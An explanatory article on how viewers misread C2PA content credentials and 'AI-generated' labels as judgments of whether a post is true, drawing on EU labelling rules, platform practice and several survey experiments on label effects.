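# How people misread content credentials and AI labels as verdicts on truth

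## What content credentials and AI labels state

A content credential is a signed record attached to an image, video, audio file or document. It describes where the file came from and how people or programs have edited it. An AI label is a visible notice, such as "AI-generated", that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter what the viewer sees. Both concern provenance, meaning the origin and editing of media. Several large platforms now show one or the other, and since August 2026 European Union law has required a label on some AI-made material. Neither mark is a finding that a post is true or false, though viewers often treat it as one.

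Suppose a post in a feed shows a real photograph of a flooded high street from 2019, with a caption that falsely places the flood in another town this morning. Another post shows an AI-generated illustration of a glacier as it stood a century ago, with a caption that correctly states how far the ice has retreated since. A platform that marks provenance without error will label the accurate glacier post "AI-generated". The false flood post will carry no label, or perhaps a camera's credential, so it will show no sign of a problem.

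What a post asserts about the world (its claim) varies independently of how someone made its picture. That gives four combinations:

| | Human-made picture | AI-made picture |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | The flood photograph with its real town and date | The glacier illustration with its accurate caption |
| **False claim** | The flood photograph passed off as this morning's | A generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, posted as news |

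A provenance mark shows which column of this table a post belongs in, but not which row. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, used the same grid for a survey, with six social media posts in each cell. They took posts from fact-checking sites and could not find enough true ones with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make the claims true. Fact-checking sites collect posts that somebody already found suspicious, so this shortage is weak evidence about feeds in general, though it may help explain why people connect AI with falsehood.

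Provenance can still help a viewer judge a claim. The Pentagon picture, a real case, is no longer evidence of an explosion once the viewer knows that a program generated it. If the flood photograph's credential included a capture date, anyone who opened the record and compared that date with the caption would see that the caption was wrong. In both cases, the viewer has to work out what the provenance implies about the claim.

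The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also distinguish authenticity from truthfulness. Authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or making, and truthfulness concerns whether it is factually correct. One of their examples of a deep fake is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results, so the video needs a label even if every figure in it is correct.

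### How a credential comes about

Suppose a press photographer takes the flood picture with a camera that supports the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. When the camera takes the picture, it writes a record, a set of statements about the file. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard record must show whether the tool created the file or opened it for editing. If the tool created a file with content in it, the record also needs a field for the type of source. The record must also contain a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The camera then signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

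An editor at the newspaper then crops and brightens the picture in a program that supports the standard. The program writes and signs a second record, which lists the camera's version as an "ingredient" and notes whether the earlier record passed its checks at that moment. A picture made from several others carries the history of each, which C2PA's explainer compares to a family tree. A program that doesn't support the standard would not have recorded the crop. Gaps like that can leave a credential incomplete or invalid even when nobody meant to deceive.

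When the newspaper posts the picture, the platform recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. If everything matches, the platform can show an icon. In practice, most viewers see nothing unless they install a browser extension, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. LinkedIn is an exception. It overlays a small "cr" pin on the image, and clicking the pin opens a panel that names the editing tool and the certificate's owner. YouTube uses the records to show that a video came from a camera.

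### What the signature proves

A valid signature is meant to establish who signed the record and whether anyone has altered the record or the file since. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), disputes that the current specifications guarantee this. Signing certificates go to vetted products, and according to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard does not attribute content to people or organizations. The signature on the flood picture therefore identifies a camera or an editing program. A newspaper that wants its name in the record has to add a separate identity statement, under an extension to the standard, and sign it with its own certificate.

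A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene as readily as one of a real event, and the signature does not cover a caption added later. According to a white paper on common questions about the technology (C2PA, 2025), a checking program confirms only that the record is well formed, untampered, tied to its file and signed by a party on the trust list. It makes no judgment about whether the provenance data are true. C2PA also says in its explainer that a file's history does not by itself settle whether what the file shows is "true, accurate or factual".

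Despite that clear disclaimer, the same explainer describes the icon as a signal that the file and its provenance are "authentic and intact", and "authentic" has several meanings. C2PA's glossary defines authenticity as a set of facts that cryptography can show to be free of tampering. The Commission uses the word for content whose origin or method of production is what it appears to be. Golaszewski and colleagues, who complain that some promotional material has overstated what C2PA delivers, use it for whether content truthfully represents real-world events. A viewer who sees the word beside an icon will probably assume something close to this last meaning, which a credential cannot support.

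An image with a content credential may come from an AI model rather than a camera. IPTC lists OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft as companies that embed credentials in their AI-generated content, and the source-type field then records the AI origin. The same pin can appear on a Leica photograph and on an image generated from a one-line prompt, but the panel behind the pin shows which is which.

### How a platform decides to show an AI label

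A platform can read the file's metadata, ask the uploader, or run a detector.

Metadata works well as long as it survives. TikTok checks uploads for C2PA records and adds an AI label when a record indicates AI origin. IPTC prefers this to detection because the label then relies on a declaration made when the content was created. But many platforms resize and recompress uploads, and C2PA acknowledges that this routinely removes or corrupts the credential. Even LinkedIn strips the record out of the image it displays, so anyone who saves and reposts that copy shares it without a credential. C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the content, which a program can use to look up a stored copy of the record. Both methods rely on statistical matching and produce misses and false matches. Neither helps if the generator never wrote a record.

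An accurate record can also produce a misleading label. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phone writes C2PA metadata when its owner edits a photo with AI. A platform that did not distinguish editing from generation would give the same label to a retouched photo and an entirely AI-generated image.

Disclosure by the uploader needs no technology. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed platform policies in March 2025, YouTube and TikTok required uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic or altered media, and Meta required it for realistic video and audio. If an uploader repeatedly failed to disclose, YouTube could remove their videos or suspend them from its partner program. But people who post AI pictures to deceive have good reason not to disclose them. Honest uploaders also have to make judgment calls. TikTok exempted edits that leave the core meaning of the content unchanged, and careful people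 could disagree about which edits qualify.

A detector estimates from the content itself whether AI produced it, so it needs neither a record nor an honest uploader. It can mistakenly leave a generated picture unlabeled or label a real photograph as AI-generated. X said in the same period that it used its own technology to find synthetic and altered media, but might not act where it could not detect them reliably.

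### Two goals of labeling

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg et al., 2023) distinguishes two goals that a labeling program might have. One is to tell viewers how content was created or edited, which is the purpose of a process-based label such as "AI-generated". The other is to make content less likely to mislead viewers, whether or not AI was involved, which is the purpose of a harm-based label such as "Misleading" or "False". In the table above, the process-based label belongs to a column and the harm-based label to a row.

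Platforms are tempted to use labels about how content was made to protect people from being misled, in large part because these labels take less work. Somebody has to investigate a claim before a platform can call it false, whereas software can read metadata or run a detector on millions of uploads. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) links the two goals, stating that the rules help people recognise AI content and that this reduces the risk of deception and manipulation. That may be true, but in 2023 hardly anyone had tested it, and Wittenberg and colleagues found little direct evidence on AI labels. Their optimism rested on a large body of research into harm-based labels, specifically warnings on content that professional fact-checkers had debunked. They also advised label designers to consider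 what viewers will infer about unlabelled content.

### Where the marks are required

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake to label it visibly. AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest also needs a visible label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Providers of generative systems must also build machine-readable marks into the output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* (Gábor, 2026) reported that day on the Hungarian site Index that the new rules had taken effect. Fines reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from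 June 2026, which the European Commission and the AI Board judged adequate in July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Commission's guidelines exempt private individuals who post deep fakes for non-professional reasons and platforms that only pass on what others upload, though the Commission strongly encourages those platforms to preserve the marks. China's rules, in force since September 2025, cover content-sharing platforms as well as AI providers. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, set August 2026 as the start date for large AI providers' duties and January 2027 as the date from which large platforms must show provenance data.

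Press coverage has sometimes confused provenance with truth. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026), published days before the European rules began to apply, described the rules' goal as letting Europeans know at once whether online content is "real or fake".

### The misreadings

Viewers can go wrong with these marks in five ways:

- A sound credential means that the post is true.
- A faulty credential means that the picture is fake.
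- An AI label means that the claim is false.
- A missing AI label means that the picture is real.
- A missing credential means that the picture is fake.

People who read a valid credential as "true" or an AI label as "false" mistake information about how an image was made for a judgment of its accuracy. Conclusions drawn from a faulty or missing mark can be wrong even about how the image was made, because platforms strip the records from real photographs and many AI images never receive a label.

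## Reading a content credential as a verdict on the picture

The main experiment on how viewers read content credentials was run before most people could have seen a credential. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) built a mock social media feed with C2PA-style panels and measured how the panels changed people's beliefs. The unflattering part of the result is a little more persuasive because C2PA funded the work and three of the five authors worked for C2PA members, two at Adobe and one at the BBC.

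Participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. The record is credible if its account of the file's history is complete and untampered, while the content is credible if the picture shows what the post claims. A spliced picture can have a flawless record if the editing program logged every step, and the record of a genuine photograph can be incomplete or altered.

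### The experiment

The 595 participants, half in the US and half in the UK, each rated nine posts twice. They first rated the posts in a plain feed that looked like Twitter. They then saw a short illustrated guide to a new icon and rated the same posts again, with the icon on each picture. Clicking it opened a panel that listed who had signed the file, when, and what edits they had made. If the picture combined several others, the panel also showed the originals. Most of the posts came from the archive of the fact-checking site Snopes, and the researchers wrote the panels' records to fit Snopes's findings about each one.

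For about half of the participants, every record looked sound. The others saw a mixture of three states:

- **Normal:** the chain of records has no abnormalities.
- **Incomplete:** someone edited the file in a program that did not update the record.
- **Invalid:** someone tampered with the chain, so a viewer should disregard everything in it from before the tampering.

The guide did not explain these states. Platforms seldom explain new labels, and the researchers wanted to imitate a real launch.

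Participants rated each post on two five-point scales. The trust scale measured how far they trusted the image to give them reliable information, and the perceived accuracy scale measured how far they agreed with a claim about it, such as that it was a real photo of trucks on an empty street in Myanmar. The researchers also computed a "correction" score, the distance a rating moved toward the right answer. If the right answer is *A* and a rating goes from *a*₁ to *a*₂, correction is |*a*₁ − *A*| − |*a*₂ − *A*|. Someone who drops from 4 to 2 on a true claim, where *A* is 5, scores 1 − 3 = −2.

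These are the average changes that Feng and colleagues found between the two rounds:

| State of the record | True claims: trust / accuracy | False claims: trust / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in feeds with only normal records | +0.05 / +0.02 | −0.24 / −0.35 |
| Normal, in mixed feeds | +0.19 / +0.20 | −0.15 / −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 / −0.45 | −0.66 / −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 / −1.24 | −0.68 / −0.57 |

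The first pair of numbers is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rows also cover different posts, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the marks' effect.

### A faulty record read as a fake picture

The "invalid" figures for true claims all come from one picture, a real news photograph of the Myanmar trucks shown with a correct claim. In the plain feed, participants who would later see the "invalid" mark rated the claim about 3.8 out of 5 on average. After they saw the mark, the average fell to about 2.6, on the doubting side of the midpoint. Participants who saw the same photograph with a normal record hardly changed their ratings.

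This comparison between groups is the strongest evidence in the study. Before-and-after ratings alone are weak evidence, because people asked the same question again after a tutorial may guess that the researchers expect a different answer. But both groups took the tutorial and rated the photograph twice. They differed in whether their feed contained faulty records, and the gap between their ratings was 1.13 points for trust and 1.16 for perceived accuracy.

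Was it a mistake to doubt the trucks? Partly, I.e. it depends on what "invalid" tells a viewer.

Feng and colleagues concede that deliberate tampering with the record justifies some suspicion of the picture. How much suspicion a failed check justifies depends on how often files fail without such tampering. An unrecorded edit is enough to cause a failure, and in its design guidance C2PA expects such failures to be frequent until more programs support the standard. Files can also start to fail as they age. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot program of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file.

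An "incomplete" mark gives even less reason for doubt, since it means only that part of the picture's history is missing. Participants still lowered their ratings of the one non-deceptive picture that carried it, an artist's rendering of immune cells from a news article. Their trust in the picture fell by 0.48 more, and their rating of its accuracy by 0.43 more, than among people who saw it with a normal record.

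The panels worked as their designers hoped on false posts, lowering trust in the deceptive composites by 0.65 to 0.75 and perceived accuracy by 0.82 to 0.92. One of these composites was a video of a dog narrowly escaping an alligator pit. Another, which only the American participants saw, showed Eric Trump holding a shovel backwards. Viewers have good reason to change their minds in such cases, because the panel shows that someone combined separate pictures. Marking the second kind of post "incomplete" made no significant difference beyond the effect of a normal record.

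The "invalid" mark also lowered belief in two false videos, one shown in each country. The claims about these videos were false, such as the claim that CNN had staged a protest in London, but the footage was unspliced. The mark moved participants toward the right answer on these videos, but it moved them further in the wrong direction on the trucks.

### A sound record read as truth

There is much less evidence for the opposite error, taking a normal record as proof that a post is true. That error should have raised belief in false posts with normal records, but on average their belief ratings fell. The one hint of it is that posts with normal records scored slightly higher in mixed feeds than the same posts did in feeds where every record was normal, by 0.08 points in trust and 0.09 in perceived accuracy, possibly because a sound record looks better next to faulty ones.

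The average for false posts also combines two very different cases. In mixed feeds, only two false posts had normal records. One was the alligator video, whose record exposed the splice. The other was a genuine photograph of a meteor above a volcano, posted with the false claim that the meteor was falling into it. The meteor came down about 10 kilometers away. An accurate record of the photograph would not contradict the claim, so this post is the study's closest equivalent to the flood photograph with the wrong town.

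Feng and colleagues report no separate result for the meteor, but their averages imply that belief in the claim rose. Perceived accuracy fell by an average of 0.25 points across the two false posts, the meteor and the alligator video, but by 0.92 for the alligator video alone, averaged over all feeds. For both numbers to hold, the meteor claim must have gained roughly 0.4 points. A second set of averages, which pairs the meteor with an honest photo of a guitar, suggests a gain closer to 0.2.

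This result is suggestive, but it comes from one photograph, and no group rated the plain feed twice to show how much ratings drift on their own. The wording is also a problem, because participants rated the claim that this was "a real photo" of a meteor falling into a volcano, and the "real photo" part is true. Some may have raised their rating because they learned that from the record.

A larger and newer experiment shows that valid credentials can raise trust, though it doesn't show that the trust is misplaced. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed news previews to 6,114 people in Norway, the UK and the US. The pictures had no credential, a logo alone, a short summary of the source, or a full panel. Participants rated how fair, accurate and unbiased the outlet's images were. On a seven-point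 scale, the logo alone raised this score by about 0.09 and the full panel by 0.77. Trust in the outlet itself rose by 0.13 with the logo and 0.50 with the full panel.

A record of where a picture came from is poor evidence that an outlet's images are unbiased, so these ratings seem to go beyond provenance. They may still be reasonable, because an outlet that opens its sourcing to inspection may deserve some extra trust, and the full panel also described how the outlet had verified the picture, which a bare C2PA record doesn't do. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it included no false posts. It does show that a panel can persuade without being accurate, because the researchers used the same placeholder text for the edits throughout and filled in some other details they could not find.

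Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025) reports a test of an icon for Norwegian news sites, based on the letter "i", with 2,032 people. Asked what the icon meant, 79% chose "more information", while about one in seven read it as some kind of check (9% associated it with fact-checking and 5% with verification of authenticity). Yet 81% thought the panel behind the icon made it easier to separate real from fake. That belief is reasonable if "fake" means a generated or altered picture, but wrong if it includes a real picture with a false caption. Respondents were not asked which they meant.

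### Color, names and explanations

Many participants in the 2023 experiment wanted a quicker signal than a panel of details. One asked for "green for trustworthy, red for untrustworthy, grey for unsure". Another liked the color change because it indicated "a problem with the image", though the change indicated a problem with the record. A third wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something more condemning, such as "unreliable source".

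Participants were still confident that they had understood the panels, rating their clarity at 4.11 out of 5 on average. But they were asked whether they had a clear idea of what the interface did, and someone can know where to click while misunderstanding what "invalid" means. A design team relying on this kind of survey question would probably conclude that the panels were fine.

Feng and colleagues found no significant differences in trust, perceived accuracy, correction or self-rated understanding when they changed the credential's name or icon. They tried the names "Content Credentials", "Content Attribution", "Content History" and "Content Provenance", and showed the icon alone, with a name, or with a name plus the signer or the state of the record. With 18 versions spread over 595 people, they could have missed small effects.

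They suggest that early versions drop color, explain terms where they appear, and be accompanied by efforts to teach users the difference between a credible record and credible content. The advice about color is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary color separately.

C2PA's design guidance, version 2.2, also supports explanations, recommending plain language, tooltips and introductory messages. Designers should not add a "valid" mark to the icon, because the icon alone already indicates a valid record, but they may add a yellow warning or a red alert when a record fails a check. This rules out the green tick that some participants wanted but permits the kind of warning that made people doubt the trucks, which is the error with stronger evidence.

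The guidance's warnings are meant to describe the record rather than the picture. For a camera photo with an unrecorded edit, it suggests the message "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance." If a record is badly malformed, it recommends hiding the record or saying there is a problem with the credentials. Naming the credentials as the faulty part is sensible, but participants in 2023 found the word "incomplete" unclear, and a viewer scrolling quickly may notice only the color. Viewers would have less to guess if the message gave the likely cause, such as an edit in a program that doesn't support credentials.

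### When the record itself is wrong

A viewer who avoids these mistakes and treats a credential only as information about a file's origin can still rely on it too much. Golaszewski and colleagues analyzed the C2PA specifications, several checking tools and the program that certifies products, and concluded that the system does not yet provide the guarantees needed for reliable deployment.

In one example, a photographer named Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. A viewer who used the first tool and concluded only that the image came from a Nikon camera would have been wrong about the image despite reading the credential correctly.

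Dates and places can mislead in the same way. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the checking tools did not detect the change. They also changed the location in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro. The phone stores the location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect. A careful viewer would compare these details with a caption. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence for now. They say that some of their suggestions were adopted in version 2.3 of the specifications in January 2026, but that none of their concerns were addressed in version 2.4 in April.

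Records also differ in how well the signing device or program protects its keys, but viewers can't see this difference if all records carry the same icon. C2PA is defining security levels for certificates, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that in February there was not yet any guidance on how those levels should affect what viewers see. The report calls such guidance critical for avoiding "misplaced trust and overreliance".

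## Reading an "AI-generated" label as a verdict on the claim

Most people know what the words "AI-generated" mean. In 2023, Ziv Epstein and colleagues gave each of more than 5,100 people in the US, Mexico, Brazil, India and China one of nine terms, and asked which of 20 kinds of content it fit. According to Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an article from MIT's business school, people linked "AI generated" most closely to content made with AI. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" to content that might mislead, whether or not AI had made it. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" changed what people took it to cover, and they treated "AI manipulated" like the other AI terms.

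Chinese speakers associated the word "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Portuguese and Spanish associated it with automation. A label that uses the word could give a Chinese reader nearly the opposite of the intended message.

On a vocabulary test, people can tell a label about how content was made from one about the harm it could do. But many of them still believe a claim less when its picture or text carries an AI label.

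### Labels on misleading pictures

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

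The first experiment compared four labels with no label. "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance.

The second experiment separated information about process from warnings about harm. A label could state that the picture was AI-generated, that someone had edited or digitally altered it, that it "could mislead people", or a combination. These are the effects in SD, compared with no label. Wittenberg and colleagues give the figures for the combined labels directly, and those for the single labels follow from the averages they report:

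| Label | Belief in the claim | Credibility of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Altered | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Misleading | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Misleading and altered | −0.28 | −0.39 |

An "AI-generated" label alone reduced belief in the claim about as much as an explicit warning that the picture could mislead. Participants also rated the AI label 0.21 SD more helpful than that warning for judging whether the content was true or false. This rating is the closest participants came to saying outright that they use AI labels to judge truth.

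The "AI-Generated" label hardly changed their willingness to share the post. It lowered it by 0.04 SD in the first experiment and 0.07 SD in the second, and either drop could be due to chance. The other three labels did reduce willingness to share in the first experiment. People also share posts because they find them entertaining or relevant, and whether a picture is AI-generated may not affect that.

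The main limitation is that every claim was misleading. A participant who thinks "AI-generated" means "false" will rate the claim lower, and so will one who reasons that a generated picture is no evidence that anything happened. Both move toward the right answer, so researchers can't tell them apart from the ratings. They need to test true claims as well to detect a misreading.

### Labels on true content

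Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 news headlines to nearly 2,000 Americans. Half were true and came from mainstream outlets, and half were false and came from fact-checking sites. Each story had its original headline and a version ChatGPT wrote from the full article.

Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. Labeling them "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered their accuracy rating by 0.21 points. The drop was similar for true and false headlines, so the label didn't help people tell them apart. Altay and Gilardi also put the label on some headlines written by people, and these lost about as much credibility.

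Participants did not treat "AI-generated" as a synonym for "False". The AI label lowered a headline's ratings by 2.66 percentage points, averaged over accuracy and willingness to share, compared with 9.33 for the "False" label.

A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, looked for the reason. Some participants saw the AI label with no explanation, and others first read one of three definitions:

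- **Weak:** a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved the clarity and style.
- **Medium:** a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- **Strong:** AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when it had no definition and by 0.08 points, a statistically indistinguishable amount, when it had the strong definition. The weak and medium definitions removed the penalty. Readers who get no explanation therefore seem to assume the strong definition, that AI did everything and nobody supervised it.

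The misreading is understandable, because it is reasonable to trust an article a bit less if nobody checked it. The mistake is assuming that an "AI-generated" label means nobody did, when the label doesn't show whether anyone checked.

Both of these experiments recruited people who had signed up to take online surveys. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a notice that ChatGPT had generated the article. This label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it.

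Before reading the article, half of the participants read a short passage explaining what generative AI is and that newsrooms had started using it. Wang and colleagues expected the passage to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their figures imply an accuracy penalty of about 0.24 points without the passage and 0.08 with it. They suggest that some of the penalty came from unfamiliarity, in which case it may have shrunk since 2024 as more people have used generative AI.

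In a study in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, four of them accurate and four based on debunked rumors. Each post appeared at random either with no label or with a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones by about 0.71. Without the notice, people rated accurate posts as much more credible than false ones, but with it they rated the two about the same.

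One proposed explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that people in China tend to see AI as objective, which helps posts that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts posts that explain things. Or the notice may have made people less sure of their judgment about both false and accurate posts. The false posts had scored low in a pretest and the accurate ones high, so uncertainty would have moved the two groups' scores closer together. Four false posts, all on health topics, are too small and narrow a sample to conclude that AI labels generally help rumors in China. But the result is evidence against the idea that labels always make people more skeptical.

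Researchers have studied true claims with AI-made pictures, like the glacier post, less than they have studied text. But in the survey that paired both true and false claims with both human-made and AI-made pictures, labeling the AI-made pictures lowered belief in the true claims too.

### Experiments in which the label did little

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a GPT-4o message in favor of the policy and gave their views again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by almost 10 points out of 100. The AI label changed that effect by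 0.11 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points. Judgments of the message's accuracy and willingness to share it didn't differ significantly either, although about 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

The result from Gallegos and colleagues conflicts less with the British experiment than it first appears to. In both experiments, an AI label didn't change people's support for a policy. The results differ on perceived accuracy, which fell by roughly 2 to 4 points out of 100 in the other text experiments. Gallegos and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a 3-point difference in support, so they could easily have missed a drop in perceived accuracy of that size. Their label also described the AI as an "expert", which may have offset some of the suspicion. And 31% of the people who saw no label guessed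 that AI had written the message, which reduces the contrast between the groups.

The kind of content probably matters too. A reader can assess an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it. The credibility of a report of an event depends much more on its source, and the credibility of a photograph of the event depends almost entirely on how it was made. An AI label should therefore reduce credibility most for pictures offered as evidence and least for arguments. The results roughly fit this pattern, but no experiment here tested all three kinds with the same label.

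A simpler explanation for some null results is that people don't notice the label. For *Human or AI?*, a report from the Canadian think tank the Dais, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) used a browser extension to rebuild the Facebook feeds of 2,472 Canadians and insert two AI-generated posts. One group saw the posts without labels, another saw them with a small disclaimer, and a third had to dismiss a full-screen notice before seeing them. The small disclaimer had no significant effect on whether people believed the posts or would share them.

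Few people may have noticed the small disclaimer. When asked whether the labeling had been effective at telling them that the content was AI-generated, 39% of those shown the disclaimer said yes, the same share as among those shown no label. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants also said they missed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. Because people can't misread a label they haven't seen, experiments that place one prominently on a single item probably overstate its effect in a busy feed.

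Li, Yang and Yu also found no significant overall effect of AI labels on credibility. Their study had 236 participants, too few to reliably detect effects as small as those in the headline experiments.

### Is it reasonable to believe the claim less?

One could object that much of this isn't misreading. The Pentagon picture was the main reason to believe there had been an explosion, so a viewer who sees an AI label on it *should* believe the claim less.

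A viewer who sees an AI label on a picture of an explosion is right to stop counting the picture as evidence, but that is different from judging the claim false. Suppose the viewer would give the explosion a 20% chance based on the caption alone, and the picture raises this to 60%. After seeing the label, the viewer should go back to about 20%. Dropping to 5% would treat the label as evidence against the explosion.

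An "AI-generated" label can sometimes be a reason to doubt the claim itself. A real explosion near the Pentagon would have produced plenty of real photographs, so a post that relies on a generated one is suspicious. This reasoning doesn't apply to the glacier illustration. Nobody could have mistaken it for evidence of the measurements in the caption, so the label shouldn't change how much readers believe them.

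An experiment could separate these cases by adding a group that sees the caption with no picture. If people who see the labeled picture believe the claim less than that group does, they are counting the label against the claim. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labeled posts only with unlabeled ones, so the whole drop in belief they found could come from people reasonably discounting the picture as evidence. Their second experiment offers some support for this explanation, since the AI label reduced the picture's credibility more than belief in the claim (0.33 SD against 0.23). The "Misleading" label reduced both by nearly the same amount.

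The defense is weaker for the headlines. ChatGPT had summarized real articles, which didn't make the true headlines any less true. But readers couldn't know that, and trusting machine-written news slightly less is defensible if they believe nobody checked it. The defense doesn't work at all for the Weibo-style posts, where the label raised belief in rumors.

Average effects also don't show how many people make the mistake. A drop of 0.2 points on a six-point scale could mean that everyone became slightly more cautious, or that one reader in ten took the label as a verdict and lowered their rating by two points. These two cases need different remedies.

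### Changing the label

The wording of a label makes some difference. In an experiment with 415 people, participants found text labeled "AI-generated" the least credible and text labeled "AI-influenced" the most credible, with the same media formats. But a gentler label that only makes people less suspicious will help false posts as much as true ones.

Definitions are more promising because they correct a specific mistake, readers' assumption that AI did all the work. But they have to be accurate. The weak definition in Altay and Gilardi's experiment said that a journalist had written the article, which is a good reason to trust it but one that a platform can seldom give. Readers would also have to see the definition. Participants in the experiment had to answer a question about it before they continued, which few people scrolling through a feed will do. The short passage in the British experiment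 seems better suited to a public information campaign, since it explained the technology without vouching for any particular article.

If someone has checked AI-generated content and found it misleading, it can be labeled as both "misleading" and "AI-generated." Together, the two labels lowered belief by 0.34 SD, more than either alone but less than the sum of their separate effects. Altay and Gilardi likewise recommend labeling false AI content as false, because the AI label has a much smaller effect. Regularly seeing these stronger labels might also teach viewers that an "AI-generated" label alone doesn't mean the content is false or misleading, but none of these experiments tested that.

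Full-screen notices make AI labels easier to notice, but they can also keep people from seeing accurate posts. In the Canadian experiment, 60% of the people shown one called the labeling effective. The share who remembered seeing the post fell from 46% to 39% for one post and from 67% to 43% for the other. Among people who did see the posts, belief and willingness to share were no lower than without a label. The notice worked by keeping people away from AI content, so it would hide the accurate glacier post as well as the fake explosion.

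Meta's "Made with AI" label, introduced in May 2024, covered too much. Meta applied it partly on the basis of signals that editing programs write into files, and photographers soon found it on real photographs. Tests by the photography site PetaPixel, described in Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, showed that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), Meta conceded that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". It changed the wording to "AI info", which people could click for details. That September it announced a second change, meant to make the label reflect how much AI had gone into a picture. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content,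 Again* (2024) described the aim as making the label look less like a penalty for photographers who had edited real photos.

The photographers were objecting to the assumption that AI had made the whole thing, the same assumption Altay and Gilardi measured in readers of headlines. The label now reads "AI info", which leaves open how much of the work AI did. Altay and Gilardi call the phrase vague and expect people to keep taking it to mean full automation. The details could correct that assumption for people who click on the label.

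European law now raises the same problem. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) lists how much generation or manipulation should trigger disclosure as one of the hardest questions in labeling. Whatever threshold regulators set, a single label will cover very different amounts of AI use. If a photo's C2PA record survives the upload, a platform could use the record's list of edits to tell viewers, for example, "AI removed an object from this photo."

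## What people conclude when a label or credential is missing

Most posts in a feed carry neither an AI label nor a visible credential, and viewers can draw opposite conclusions from that. Suppose somebody posts the 2019 flood photograph without either. A viewer who takes AI labels as warnings may think the photograph is real because it has no label, while one who takes a camera's credential as a mark of authenticity may think it is fake because it has no credential.

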